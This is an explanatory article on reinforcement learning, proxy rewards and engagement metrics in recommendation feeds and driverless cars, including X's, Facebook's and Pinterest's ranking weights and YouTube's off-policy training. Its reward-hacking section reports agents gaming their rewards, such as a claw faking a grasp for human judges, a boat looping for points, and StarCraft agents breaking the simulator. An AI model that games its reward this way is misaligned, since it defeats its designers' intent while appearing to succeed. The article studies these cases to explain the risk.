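# Reinforcement Learning in Content Recommendation and Self-Driving Cars

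## Reinforcement learning, rewards and proxies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a number that scores the result, and learns to favour actions that score higher. The method became famous through games, above all in 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. It is also used in recommender systems, which choose the next video or post on somebody's phone, and in driverless cars.

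Developers of recommendation systems and self-driving cars want results that are hard to express as a number, such as a feed worth spending an evening on or a drive that a careful passenger would call good. Computers can count narrower things, such as minutes watched or metres driven without a collision. A system that learns from these measures gets better at increasing them, but whether the feed or the driving also improves depends on how the measures relate to what the developers want.

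### The loop, the policy and the return

At each step, the learner receives an observation, takes an action, and gets a reward, which is a single number. The world then changes, partly because of the action, and the next observation arrives. In a feed, the observation might be a person's recent viewing history, the action is the next video, and the reward might be the minutes the person watches. In a car, the observation comes from cameras and other sensors many times a second, the action sets the steering, throttle and brake, and the reward might add a little for progress and subtract a lot for a crash.

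The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters. Observations are always partial. Viewing records do not show whether the viewer has left the room, and a car's cameras cannot capture a child hidden behind a parked van. Policies therefore often use past observations as well as the latest one.

Training aims at the return, the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards usually counting for less:

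G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor, γ (gamma), lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters. A discount factor of 1 − 1/T corresponds to looking roughly T steps ahead, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length survey of the field. For example, γ = 0.95 means a horizon of about 20 steps, or about two seconds if each step lasts a tenth of a second.

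For a car with those settings, a crash five seconds away is fifty steps off, so its penalty enters the return at 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent of its full weight. Raising γ to 0.99 increases the weight to about 61 per cent. In a feed where each step is one video, γ = 0.95 gives an effective horizon of about twenty videos, and whether the person opens the app next week has almost no weight. So when designers choose a discount factor, they are partly specifying what they want, even though the choice looks technical.

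Learning algorithms try to maximise the return in two main ways. Value-based methods estimate Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in situation s and acting well from then on. After each step, the algorithm moves its old estimate part of the way towards the sum of the reward it just received and γ times the best estimate for the new situation. Over many updates, the penalty for a crash therefore lowers the estimates for the actions that led to it, back to the moment when braking would have prevented it. Policy-based methods adjust the policy's parameters directly to raise the expected return. Many systems combine the two methods.

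### One decision or many

A bandit is the simplest version of this set-up. The name comes from the slot machine. The learner pulls one of several levers, receives the payout, and the round ends. In a contextual bandit, the learner also gets some information before choosing. The survey's example is online advertising, where the context is the web page, the action is the advertisement, and the reward is a click. The learner still has to balance using options that have worked against trying those it has little data on, but its choice doesn't affect which page comes next.

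Full reinforcement learning drops that last assumption. In the terms of *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), a bandit problem is a one-shot interaction, whereas in reinforcement learning the state evolves in response to the learner's actions. *Human-inspired, Task-Dimension-Guided Exploration for Efficient Learning in High Dimensions* (2026) draws the same line through recommendation: bandits treat each recommendation as a one-step decision, and reinforcement learning extends the problem to sequences that maximise long-term engagement. (Engagement is the industry's word for recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes and shares.)

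Suppose a sensational clip would hold a person for five minutes, after which they close the app. The first part of a good series would hold them for three minutes and lead to two more parts of three minutes each. A bandit that has learned these figures picks the clip because it compares only the immediate rewards, 5 and 3. Full reinforcement learning also counts later rewards, so with γ = 0.9 it values the series at 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 = 8.13 and picks it over the clip, which is still worth 5. Looking further ahead can sometimes lead to better recommendations, but the calculation counts later minutes regardless of why the person keeps watching, so a video that leaves somebody unable to put the phone down would score just as well if it led to the same viewing time.

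The one-step version makes little sense for driving, because most of an action's important effects come later. Braking now, for example, affects where the car will be in one second.

In supervised learning, unlike both of these, someone supplies examples with the right answers, and the network learns to reproduce those answers. A feed can use it to predict whether a person will click on a post, then sort posts by that prediction. Imitation learning applies the same idea to behaviour. The examples are situations that human drivers met, the answers are what the drivers did, and the policy learns to do the same without using a reward.

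*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) distinguishes objectives by what they evaluate. An objective based on imitation evaluates the actions themselves, while one based on outcomes evaluates their results and so can reward success that nobody knows how to demonstrate. But because the designers have not vetted how the learner reaches the outcome, a capable learner may find a way that they would have ruled out.

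### Whose actions the learner learns from

On-policy methods learn from actions that the current policy chose. Off-policy methods can also learn from actions that any other policy chose, including an older version of the system or a human. This difference determines what data a company can use. A video service has enormous logs, but they contain no evidence about videos that its previous ranking system never showed. Recorded human driving has a similar gap, because careful drivers seldom get into the dangerous situations that a learner most needs to know how to recover from.

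A system can fill such gaps by trying actions and observing the results. In one common method, it usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally takes a random one. In a content feed, each trial does little harm. A user swipes away a dull video, the system learns from that within seconds, and it can repeat the experiment across many users. On a public road, a random action might be a swerve into the next lane. Trial and error for driving therefore belongs mostly in simulation, where crashes hurt no one but other road users behave only as realistically as their models allow.

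"Cheap" here refers to what one trial costs the company. If a video harms a viewer and the recorded reward doesn't reflect that harm, the trial still looks cheap in the data.

### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

A proxy reward is a measurable reward that stands in for what the designers want. The true goal may be too vague to measure, or clear but too rarely reached to learn from. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of 26 cases of surprising machine behaviour, gives the example of NetHack, a dungeon game whose final goal is easy to detect but almost never reached. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game's score, which rises with kills, gold and progress downwards. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters.

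Reward hacking means gaining reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. The term covers three faults that need different fixes.

A reward can omit something that matters. A feed that learns only from watch time gets no signal about whether people regret the time they spent watching, and a car that learns only from progress and collisions gets none about how frightening the ride was. Designers can fix this by adding what is missing to the reward, if they can measure it.

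*The reward is a bad measurement.* In this case, the designers choose the right goal but measure it inaccurately. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched video of a robot claw and judged whether it had grasped an object. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, so that the claw only appeared to be holding it. The researchers added visual cues to help the judges estimate depth, which solved this particular problem.

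*The policy finds a loophole.* In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets along the course, and researchers at OpenAI assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, their agent circled in a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It caught fire and collided with other boats, but scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players. The same reward might have worked well enough with a different layout of targets. Fixing one loophole can also expose another. Agents in a StarCraft II benchmark earned reward for damaging enemy units, and learned to let the enemies' shields regenerate so that they could damage them again. After the designers fixed this, the agents broke the simulator.

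These categories overlap in practice. The lagoon example could also count as an omission, since the score did not require finishing the race. The best way to classify a failure is by the repair that would help.

A designer cannot rule out reward hacking by checking that the proxy and the true reward are correlated. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports a test of this in four simulated environments. Agents hacked their rewards even where the two had a significant positive correlation, and the correlation was negative in only one environment. It was also lower for fully trained policies than for early ones. The correlation depends on the policy, because the policy determines which situations come up, so it can change as training changes the policy.

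*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines proxies and reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy must correlate positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy does. In the paper's traffic example, higher average speed correlated with shorter commutes under typical human driving, but the policy that optimised average speed achieved less true reward than human driving did.

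The definition sets a clear but lenient threshold. A new ranking system that fell far short of its potential would still not count as reward hacking if it beat the old one. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) starts from a remedy the definition suggests, which is to keep the new policy close to the base policy, and closer still when the correlation is weak.

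### When the reward leaves out something people value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled the omission fault to find out when it is harmful to optimise a reward that includes only some of what people care about. In their model the state of the world has L attributes, each with a minimum value. Raising any attribute increases true value but also uses up a limited resource, such as time, attention or money, so once the limit is reached, more of one attribute means less of another. The proxy depends on fewer than L attributes and rises with each one it includes, and the optimiser raises the proxy as far as the resource limit allows.

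The first theorem states that if the process settles at some state, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its minimum. If a neglected attribute were above its minimum, the optimiser could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

Suppose a feed has 10 units of effort to divide between raising watch time (w) and keeping people informed (i). The true value is √w + √i, so both matter and each has diminishing returns. The proxy is only √w.

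| w | i | Proxy (√w) | True value (√w + √i) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Starting from the top row, the optimiser increases the true value until it peaks at 4.47, at the even split. Beyond that point, the proxy keeps rising while the true value falls. The last unit of effort adds 0.16 to the proxy but lowers the true value by 0.84. Anyone watching only the proxy column would see steady improvement.

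The loss in this example is limited because i cannot go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem concerns unlimited losses and requires two further conditions. First, for any chosen level of value, the feasible states at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Second, the lower limit of some neglected attribute must be low enough for real damage to occur before the attribute reaches it. Under these conditions, optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually takes true value below any given level. If each square root √x in the example is replaced with −e^(−x) and i can fall as far as −10, the even split is worth about −0.01 and the proxy's optimum, at w = 20, is worth about −22,000.

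Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. True value is the sum of all four, but the proxy includes only the first two. The sum of the attributes' squares cannot exceed 100. As the recommender optimizes the proxy, true value rises, levels off and then drops. The figures are invented. Because the limit on the squares keeps every attribute between −10 and 10, the example can show gain turning to loss but not the unlimited loss in the second theorem.

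The theorems assume that the proxy never changes and that the optimiser raises it as far as possible. Relaxing either assumption reduces the risk for a real feed. If the optimiser must leave the neglected attributes as it found them, every gain in the proxy also raises true value. For example, starting from w = 1 and i = 4 with five units unspent, it would raise w to 6 and true value from 3.00 to 4.45. However, this requires somebody to protect attributes that nobody has listed.

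The alternative is to revise the proxy as things change, rewarding whatever currently yields the most value per unit of resource. In the table, that means rewarding w until the split is even and then stopping. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this brings improvement if the optimiser wastes nothing and moves slowly compared with how often people check on it. If the optimiser might be wasteful, the only safe instruction in the worst case is to switch the system off at once.

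Work on limited optimisation supports the same conclusion. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves, for a broad family of methods, that the true reward switches between rising and falling at most once as optimisation of a proxy intensifies. Marklund and colleagues show that, under their conditions, sufficiently capable optimisation of a fixed outcome-based objective tends towards catastrophe, while the right amount of restraint can leave people better off than no optimisation. They assume an optimiser that has knowledge of its environment and finds the best possible policy, and no recommendation feed or self-driving car fits that description. They also note that most known examples of reward hacking are benign.

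### Which failures belong to reinforcement learning

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument applies however the optimiser works. A person adjusting a ranking formula by hand to raise watch time would run into the same trade-off. This matters because much of what the public encounters in these products did not come from reinforcement learning.

Many feeds rank items using supervised models that predict engagement. *A Practical Algorithm for Feature-Rich, Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2026) describes the prevalent recommenders of recent years as neural networks that learn only from historical data and do not explore. Engineers likewise train much of a driving system to imitate human drivers, and perception, which recognises objects such as cyclists, is largely supervised learning.

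When a feed fills with clickbait because its operator sorts posts by predicted clicks, the fault lies in the objective, and replacing the predictor with a reinforcement learner would not change that objective. When a car trained to copy human drivers mishandles a scene missing from its training data, the failure is not reward hacking, because the training used no reward. Reinforcement learning adds its own risks. It searches for behaviour that nobody demonstrated, and when it counts later rewards, it can increase them by changing the situation it will face next, which in a feed includes the user.

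## What a feed counts as reward

When somebody opens a feed, the service has to pick a few dozen posts out of thousands. Most large services predict what the person would do with each candidate, combine the predictions into one number, and sort by it. The usual formula is a weighted sum:

score = Σ wᵢ · P(actionᵢ)

Here P(actionᵢ) is the probability that this viewer will take a given action, such as liking the post, replying to it or hiding it. A supervised model estimates these probabilities from past behaviour. The weights wᵢ express how much the company wants each action. Company staff usually choose the weights, but the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou trains a network to produce the combined score.

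Suppose post A has a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply, while post B has a 0.04 chance of a like and a 0.03 chance of a reply. If likes and replies count equally, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.07, so A ranks higher. If a reply counts ten times as much as a like, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.34. B ranks higher whenever a reply is worth more than three likes, even though the predictions haven't changed.

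Adding up the viewer's actual responses using those weights would give a reward, and the score estimates the average of that reward. Sorting by the score is therefore a one-step decision, as in a bandit problem.

### The weights X has published

The best public example is Twitter (now X), which released ranking code in March 2023. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that no major platform had published its engagement formula before. Twitter kept the formula's weights in a file separate from the code because it changed them often, and it had already revised them once by the time he wrote.

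Later releases disclosed less for a while. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the roughly 615,000 lines of the 2025 version back from the finished timeline. They found 13 points where running code depended on something X had left out, including the production weights. X's May 2026 documentation gave the weighted-sum formula without any values (X, 2026). In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun called a release from earlier that year "redacted".

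That changed on 13 August 2026, when X added a file of working weights, according to Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"). X has kept revising the weights, and the table compares three versions. The 2023 figures come from Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. Most of the August figures come from a reading of the code in JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. The December figures come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, an outside reader who goes through each release with an AI model's help.

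| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | not given |
| Reply to an original post, where viewer and author follow each other | no separate weight | 20 | 20 |
| Reply that the author engages with | 75 | not given | not given |
| Copying the post's link | none | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74 (all negative feedback) | −43.2 | −55.72 |
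| Report | −369 | −234 | −234 |

Multiplying every weight by the same number would leave the order of posts unchanged, so weights can be meaningfully compared only within a column. Measured in likes, the penalty for "not interested" shrank from 86 to 79 between August and December. Its weight grew from 43.2 to 55.72, and Mick describes the penalty as having increased, but X raised the weight of a like by a larger proportion.

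Outside research can also rely on outdated weights. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) describes a simulation of X's ranking with 50,000 users that used the 2023 weights, under which a reply counts 27 times as much as a like. In the August configuration, a reply counts ten times as much as a like, as in the example above.

People divided the size of the negative weight on reports (234) by the weight on likes (0.5) and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. As JOPR points out, the weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, and the formula does not count likes or reports the post has already received. Rare actions need large weights to have any influence. If a viewer has a 5 per cent chance of liking a post and a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting it, the chance of a like adds 0.025 to the post's score and the chance of a report subtracts about 0.023.

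Small differences in those rare probabilities can decide the order. Under the August weights, post A from the earlier example scores 0.10 and post B scores 0.17. An extra 1 in 600 chance of "not interested" would erase B's lead. So the ranking depends heavily on how accurately the model predicts the events for which it has the fewest examples.

The rest of the August system combines learning with hand-set rules. A neural network called Phoenix makes about sixty predictions for each candidate. People still choose the weights used to sum these predictions, although X said in May that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature". The system then adjusts the total. JOPR found that a second post by the same author keeps 62.5 per cent of its score and a third keeps 43.75 per cent. Posts from accounts that the viewer doesn't follow keep 75 per cent. The system can also lift one little-seen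 post by a small account to around fifteenth place, and it spreads out similar posts. Fifty posts remain after these steps, and the viewer gets 35 of them.

X has also started rewarding attention that people don't choose to give. In 2023, Narayanan was pleased that Twitter apparently didn't predict how long a viewer would pause over a post, because people will slow down to stare at trash they would never like or share. The August formula gave 0.004 for each predicted second of viewing. By December, clicking into a post and staying for ten seconds earned a bonus of 0.385. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported that Musk, who owns X, said in October that the company was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading.

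### YouTube: clicks, minutes, survey answers

YouTube has used watch time for longer. In its first years of recommending videos, it relied largely on clicks. A click records a response to the title and thumbnail, so uploaders could attract clicks with a misleading picture. YouTube switched to watch time in 2012. Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering there, wrote in 2021 that views immediately fell by 20 per cent and that the company accepted the loss. In 2016, Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin of Google described how they had trained a ranking network that still learned from clicks, but with each click weighted by how long the person then watched.

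Minutes watched were also a flawed measure, because people sit through videos that they later wish they had skipped. YouTube therefore began asking some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and it counted time as "valued" only if the rating was four or five. Very few people answer surveys, so the company trained a model on the answers it had to predict how everyone else would have answered. A reward model is a network that supplies the reward by predicting how good an output is.

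These invented figures show how the choice of measure determines which video wins. Each row describes what happens when YouTube shows a video to 100 people.

| Video | Clicks | Minutes per click | Viewers giving 4 or 5 stars | Total minutes | Valued minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading thumbnail | 20 | 0.5 | 10% | 10 | 1 |
| Long televised row | 8 | 10 | 30% | 80 | 24 |
| Repair tutorial | 6 | 7 | 80% | 42 | 34 |

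Clicks favour the first video, minutes the second and valued minutes the third. (The last column assumes that satisfied and dissatisfied viewers watch for equally long.)

Surveys come closest to measuring what the company wants to know, but people who answer may differ from those who don't, and a rating given straight after a video can't reflect regret felt later. Survey answers stay independent of the ranking when they are used only to check a feed. For example, an account of Twitter's ranking in TensorFlow (2019) cited user surveys as evidence that people preferred a ranked timeline. But once a system searches for videos with high *predicted* ratings, it will also find videos that the predictor overrates, and only new survey answers can reveal those errors. According to Goodrow, YouTube held some answers back from training to test the predictions.

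### Facebook's points for conversation

Facebook faced a similar complaint about passive viewing and chose a different remedy. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", and said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. He argued that talking with friends was better for people than scrolling through videos. The company also had another motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined during 2017, according to internal documents that Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz described in the Wall Street Journal in September 2021.

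In the new scheme, a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare earned five, and a substantial comment earned thirty. Facebook scaled the points according to how the people involved knew each other, but a long comment still counted as substantial even if it was angry.

Facebook's own researchers later found that misinformation and violent or toxic material were unusually common among reshared posts. They also wrote that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it now spread further. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80 per cent negative. The estimate is self-reported, and parties have other reasons to go negative, but it fits what the scoring rewarded. In response to the Journal's report, Facebook said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions,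 some of which had been growing for decades.

Facebook had been giving extra credit to posts it expected to set off long chains of reshares. Staff proposed dropping that credit, and in 2020 the company did so for posts about health and civic matters. According to an internal memo from that April, Zuckerberg didn't want to go further if it meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions. Two years after introducing that measure as a means to an end, the company was judging fixes by whether they lowered it.

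Some of the other repairs only changed weights. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in the Washington Post in October 2021 that the angry-face reaction had once counted as much as five likes. Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts drawing many angry faces were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. The company cut the reaction's weight to zero in September 2020.

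When Twitter published its weights in 2023, *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, compared the heavy weight on replies with Facebook's scheme. In November 2026, X added a partial remedy for reply bait, with labels for posts that push readers to reply, share or click. A post labeled as reply bait is supposed to get no credit for its predicted replies. Mick found that since early December X has looked up the labels for the top 200 candidates while assembling a feed, but the last switch in the ranking step isn't public, so the rule may not yet be live. It would close one loophole, and it depends on another model, X's Grok, to distinguish bait from sincere questions.

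### Waiting for people to come back

All these measures score what a person does within minutes of seeing an item. Many companies would rather reward retention, or whether people return over later days or weeks. A disappointed viewer may click today but stay away next month, and only a retention measure would reflect that absence.

Whether a user returns is a poor training signal for three reasons, which Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) draw from their work at Pinterest in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*. First, the signal is sparse, since a person may see hundreds of items in a week and produce one data point at the end of it. Second, it arrives late, so ordinary discounting gives it almost no weight. Third, it is hard to attribute. A discount factor of 0.9965 per item would let a visit 200 items later keep half its weight, but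 the learner would then have to separate the influence of everything in between.

Attribution is the worst of the three problems. The person may have come back because of one recipe, the general quality of the feed, or rainy weather. Suppose showing one particular item raises the chance of a return from 50.0 to 50.1 per cent. By a standard rule of thumb, an experiment would need about four million people in each group to detect the difference reliably, and the service has billions of items, too many to test this way.

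### Pinterest's early signals

Wang and colleagues would like to maximise the discounted sum of rewards, where the reward at each step is 1 if the user returns and stays active within a set period, and 0 otherwise. They look for behaviour within a session that predicts this return, even after controlling for related behaviour.

The team at Pinterest, a service for collecting images called Pins, looked for promising signals in what people did on a chosen "pivot day". It studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4 per cent of them went on to be active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The team used a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to identify that 4 per cent from around a thousand candidate measures of pivot-day behaviour. The model scored between 0.65 and 0.70 on a scale (AUC) where 0.5 is guessing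 and 1 is perfect. This was accurate enough to separate useful measures from poor ones, but far from enough to predict who would stay.

People who did more of almost anything on the pivot day were more likely to come back. To adjust for volume, the researchers divided each action count by the number of Pins the person had seen, then compared the result with that person's recent habit. After this adjustment, clicks were negatively associated with returning. For example, someone who usually clicks 8 Pins in 100 and today clicks 15 in 300 has clicked more but at a lower rate, and the lower rate is associated with returning. Saving Pins, following a trail from one Pin to related ones, and exploring several subjects in depth were positively associated with returning on both measures. Dabbling in many subjects was positively associated with returning before the adjustment and negatively associated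 after it.

The team also linked single actions to return visits. After a user enlarged a Pin on the home feed (a "closeup") and saved it, the session lasted another 7.8 page views on average, compared with 4.45 from the home feed in general. Users returned about 2.2 hours sooner after sessions longer than five minutes than after shorter ones. Wang and colleagues say these findings are observational. People who already love Pinterest would save more, stay longer and come back sooner even if none of these caused the others.

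From the screening they built three kinds of reward.

The first credits a recommended Pin for every save, download or screenshot that follows in the session, with later actions discounted more. With a discount factor of 0.9 and equal weights, a save three steps later and a download five steps later would give the original Pin 0.81 + 0.66 = 1.47. This is the return from reinforcement learning, cut off at the end of the session. Pinterest trains supervised models to predict it from logged sessions rather than using reinforcement learning to train a policy on it, because the team considers the usual policy-based methods hard to train and deploy across the whole product.

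The second penalizes shallow closeups, where a user enlarges a Pin, leaves almost immediately and does nothing of value afterwards. The third rewards engagement with something new to the user. The system represents interests as points in a space where similar things lie close together, and a Pin counts as new if it is far enough from all of the user's existing interests. Pinterest gives these examples double weight in training.

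The signals mostly go into the same formula that X uses, a weighted sum of predictions, in which the shallow-closeup prediction has a negative weight. An automated search proposes the weights, and staff choose a setting that holds immediate engagement steady while improving measures of retention. The team also rebuilt its data system so that a new reward goes from idea to experiment in about two days instead of three weeks.

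Pinterest then ran A/B tests, live experiments in which only randomly chosen users get the changed system. The home feed tests used 1.5 per cent of traffic for three to four weeks. In the results, a "successful session" is one with at least one action such as a save, a search or a closeup.

| Surface | Added reward | Successful sessions | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home feed | Later downloads and screenshots | +0.36% | Weekly users +0.1%, time +0.10% |
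| Home feed | Penalty for shallow closeups | +0.16% | Time +0.35%, unsuccessful sessions −0.40% |
| Home feed | New interests | +0.1% | Saves +0.42%, time +0.15% |
| Related Pins | Later engagement | +0.15% | Weekly users up, no figure given |
| Related Pins | Penalty for shallow closeups | +0.14% | Sessions over 5 minutes +0.70% |
| Search | Later engagement | not given | Searches leading to a significant action +0.25% |
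| Notifications | Later engagement | +0.14% | Weekly users +0.11% |

The gains are small, as they usually are on a mature service, but Wang and colleagues report that all of them are statistically significant. Some rows are better evidence about retention than others. The first reward gives credit for downloads and screenshots, so the 0.7 per cent rise in both during its test is unsurprising, and successful sessions also overlap with the rewarded behaviour. The rise in weekly users, about one extra person per thousand, is the most direct sign that more people came back.

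### Whether returning is better evidence than clicking

Retention has an advantage over clicks because people click before they know what they will get and return after they know. A service can therefore win a click with a false promise more easily than a month of visits. In its account of Twitter's ranking, TensorFlow went further, inferring that people came back more because they found the service more useful, informative and fun.

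People who return to an app more often may well value it more. But somebody who opens it out of habit, and wishes they didn't, produces the same record as somebody who values each visit. So does a parent who has to check the page where the school posts its notices. Pinterest's ideal objective would give each of these returns a reward of 1. The notifications result is especially hard to interpret because a notification prompts people to come back. The 0.11 per cent increase in weekly users may have come from reminders that people welcomed more, or from more effective interruptions.

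Another difficulty is that the early signals predict retention only under the system that produced the data. In a hypothetical feed, 100 people are planning a kitchen and 900 are browsing casually. The planners all save Pins, and 80 of them return. The browsers save nothing, and 180 of them return. Saving looks like an excellent predictor of retention, since 80 per cent of savers return, compared with 20 per cent of the others. A new ranker then learns to show 300 of the browsers something they will save on a whim. The number of savers quadruples, but the same 260 people return, and the return rate among savers falls to 35 per cent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that fixed proxies for retention become outdated in this way as people and content change. They argue that deriving the rewards from current behaviour helps. This does keep the predictions up to date, but it wouldn't by itself reveal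 that a save had come to mean less.

An A/B test that measures whether users actually return would reveal when a reward is hurting retention, if the test runs long enough and looks at the right users. Pinterest's first version of the shallow-closeup penalty used a one-second limit for all users. The overall home-feed figures improved, and only longer measurement showed that retention was getting worse among less active users and that the home feed was taking engagement from other parts of the service. A half-second limit worked better for these users. With separate limits and retuned weights, the trends in daily and weekly users were positive for both groups.

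The reported tests included no survey question about whether users were glad they had returned. The closest measures of opinion in the results are how often people hid and reported Pins, both of which fell under the revised penalty.

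## Learning what to recommend from logged behaviour

Once a company has chosen a reward, it has to learn which recommendations produce it, and most of its evidence comes from logs of its own past recommendations. A learning algorithm that treats those logs as a representative sample of the millions of available videos will tend to repeat the old system's choices.

Game-playing programs can generate the data they need by playing against themselves millions of times. In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2019) ruled out a similar approach for YouTube because nobody could simulate its viewers realistically enough. They trained on logs instead and corrected for bias from the way the logs were collected. Another Google team described a different approach, SlateQ, in 2019. Both teams tested their systems on real viewers, which was rare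 at the time. Their papers describe YouTube in 2018 and 2019 and should not be read as descriptions of its current system.

YouTube chose recommendations in two stages. Several "candidate generators" each picked promising videos out of millions, and a separate ranking model then sorted their picks. Chen and colleagues' system was one of the generators, so it only partly determined which recommendations users saw.

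### From logs to a gradient

The system used a recurrent network, which updates its memory after each event, to summarise a viewer's history as a list of numbers, s. Each video a had a list of its own, vₐ, and the match between the two determined the video's probability:

π(a|s) = exp(s·vₐ) / Σ_b exp(s·v_b)

This function is called a softmax. It makes every probability positive and makes them add up to 1.

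Take a single recommendation first. If R(s, a) is the return that follows video a, the policy's expected return is J = Σₐ π(a|s)·R(s, a). The gradient of J, written ∇J, is the direction in which to change the network's parameters to raise J fastest:

∇J = Σₐ R(s, a)·∇π(a|s) = Σₐ π(a|s)·R(s, a)·∇log π(a|s)

The second step works because the gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π, which turns the sum into an average over the videos that the policy would show. A learner can estimate that average by showing videos and recording the returns, then raise each video's log-probability in proportion to the return that followed. This algorithm, called REINFORCE, dates from 1992. For a sequence of recommendations, the same formula applies at every step, with R as the discounted return from that step onwards.

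YouTube's logs, however, came from older policies, which Chen and colleagues call β (beta). Multiplying and dividing each term by β(a|s) turns the formula into an average over the logs:

∇J = Σₐ β(a|s)·[π(a|s)/β(a|s)]·R(s, a)·∇log π(a|s)

The ratio in square brackets is the importance weight. If the old system showed a video 2 per cent of the time and the new policy would show it 6 per cent of the time, each logged showing counts three times. If the new policy would show it only 1 per cent of the time, each logged showing counts as half a showing.

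Chen and colleagues tried this in a simulation with ten videos, where video 1 earns a reward of 1, video 2 earns 2, and so on. The old policy favoured low-reward videos, showing video 1 ten times in 55 and video 10 only once. Without the weight, the learner picks each video with probability proportional to its reward times its old frequency. Videos 1 and 10 then get the same probability, about 4.5 per cent, because video 10 has ten times the reward but appeared a tenth as often. The average reward rises from 4 under the old policy to 5.5, whereas always picking video 10 would earn 10. With the weight, the learner settled on video 10.

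### Keeping the weights under control

The exact correction for a sequence multiplies the current video's ratio by a ratio for every later video, and by another for how often each policy brings viewers into the current situation. These products vary so much that a few logged sessions can dominate an update. For example, twenty ratios of 1.5 multiply to about 3,300, while twenty ratios of 0.5 multiply to about one millionth. Chen and colleagues kept only the current video's ratio, which makes the estimate much less noisy but slightly biased. The possible bias grows as the new policy differs more from the old one.

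The team also had to estimate β, because YouTube could not simply log it. Many systems had contributed to the logs, including some outside the team's control and some that always made the same choice in the same situation. The team therefore gave the network a second softmax output, which learned to predict how likely the mixture of old systems was to show each video to a given viewer. If one old system always chose video a and another, serving equally many people, always chose video b, the right estimate would be 0.5 for each. The second output learned from every video shown, including the ignored ones, while the policy learned only from videos that had earned some reward.

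Even a single ratio can be very large when β is very small. The production system capped the weight at e³ (about 20). When the team raised the cap to e⁵ (about 148) in a live test, viewing time fell by 0.52 per cent. They think a policy trained with a higher cap can overfit to a few logged videos that happened to earn a high reward.

### Recommending a whole page

So far the method looks for the single best video, but YouTube shows a page of them. Chen and colleagues modelled the page as K draws from π with the duplicates removed. A video with probability π then appears on the page with probability

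α = 1 − (1 − π)^K

The learner should now care about α, the chance that the video appears at all. Replacing π with α in the weighted gradient and applying the chain rule gives the old update times one extra factor:

dα/dπ = K(1 − π)^(K−1)

For a page of ten videos, the factor behaves like this:

| Probability in one draw (π) | Chance of appearing on the page (α) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 9.1 |
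| 0.10 | 0.65 | 3.9 |
| 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.40 |

A good video that starts with a probability of 1 per cent gets updates about nine times the usual size. A video at 30 per cent already appears on 97 pages out of 100, so raising its probability further would gain little, and its updates shrink to 0.40 of their usual size. Softmax probabilities must add up to 1, so raising the favourite's probability less leaves more for other good videos.

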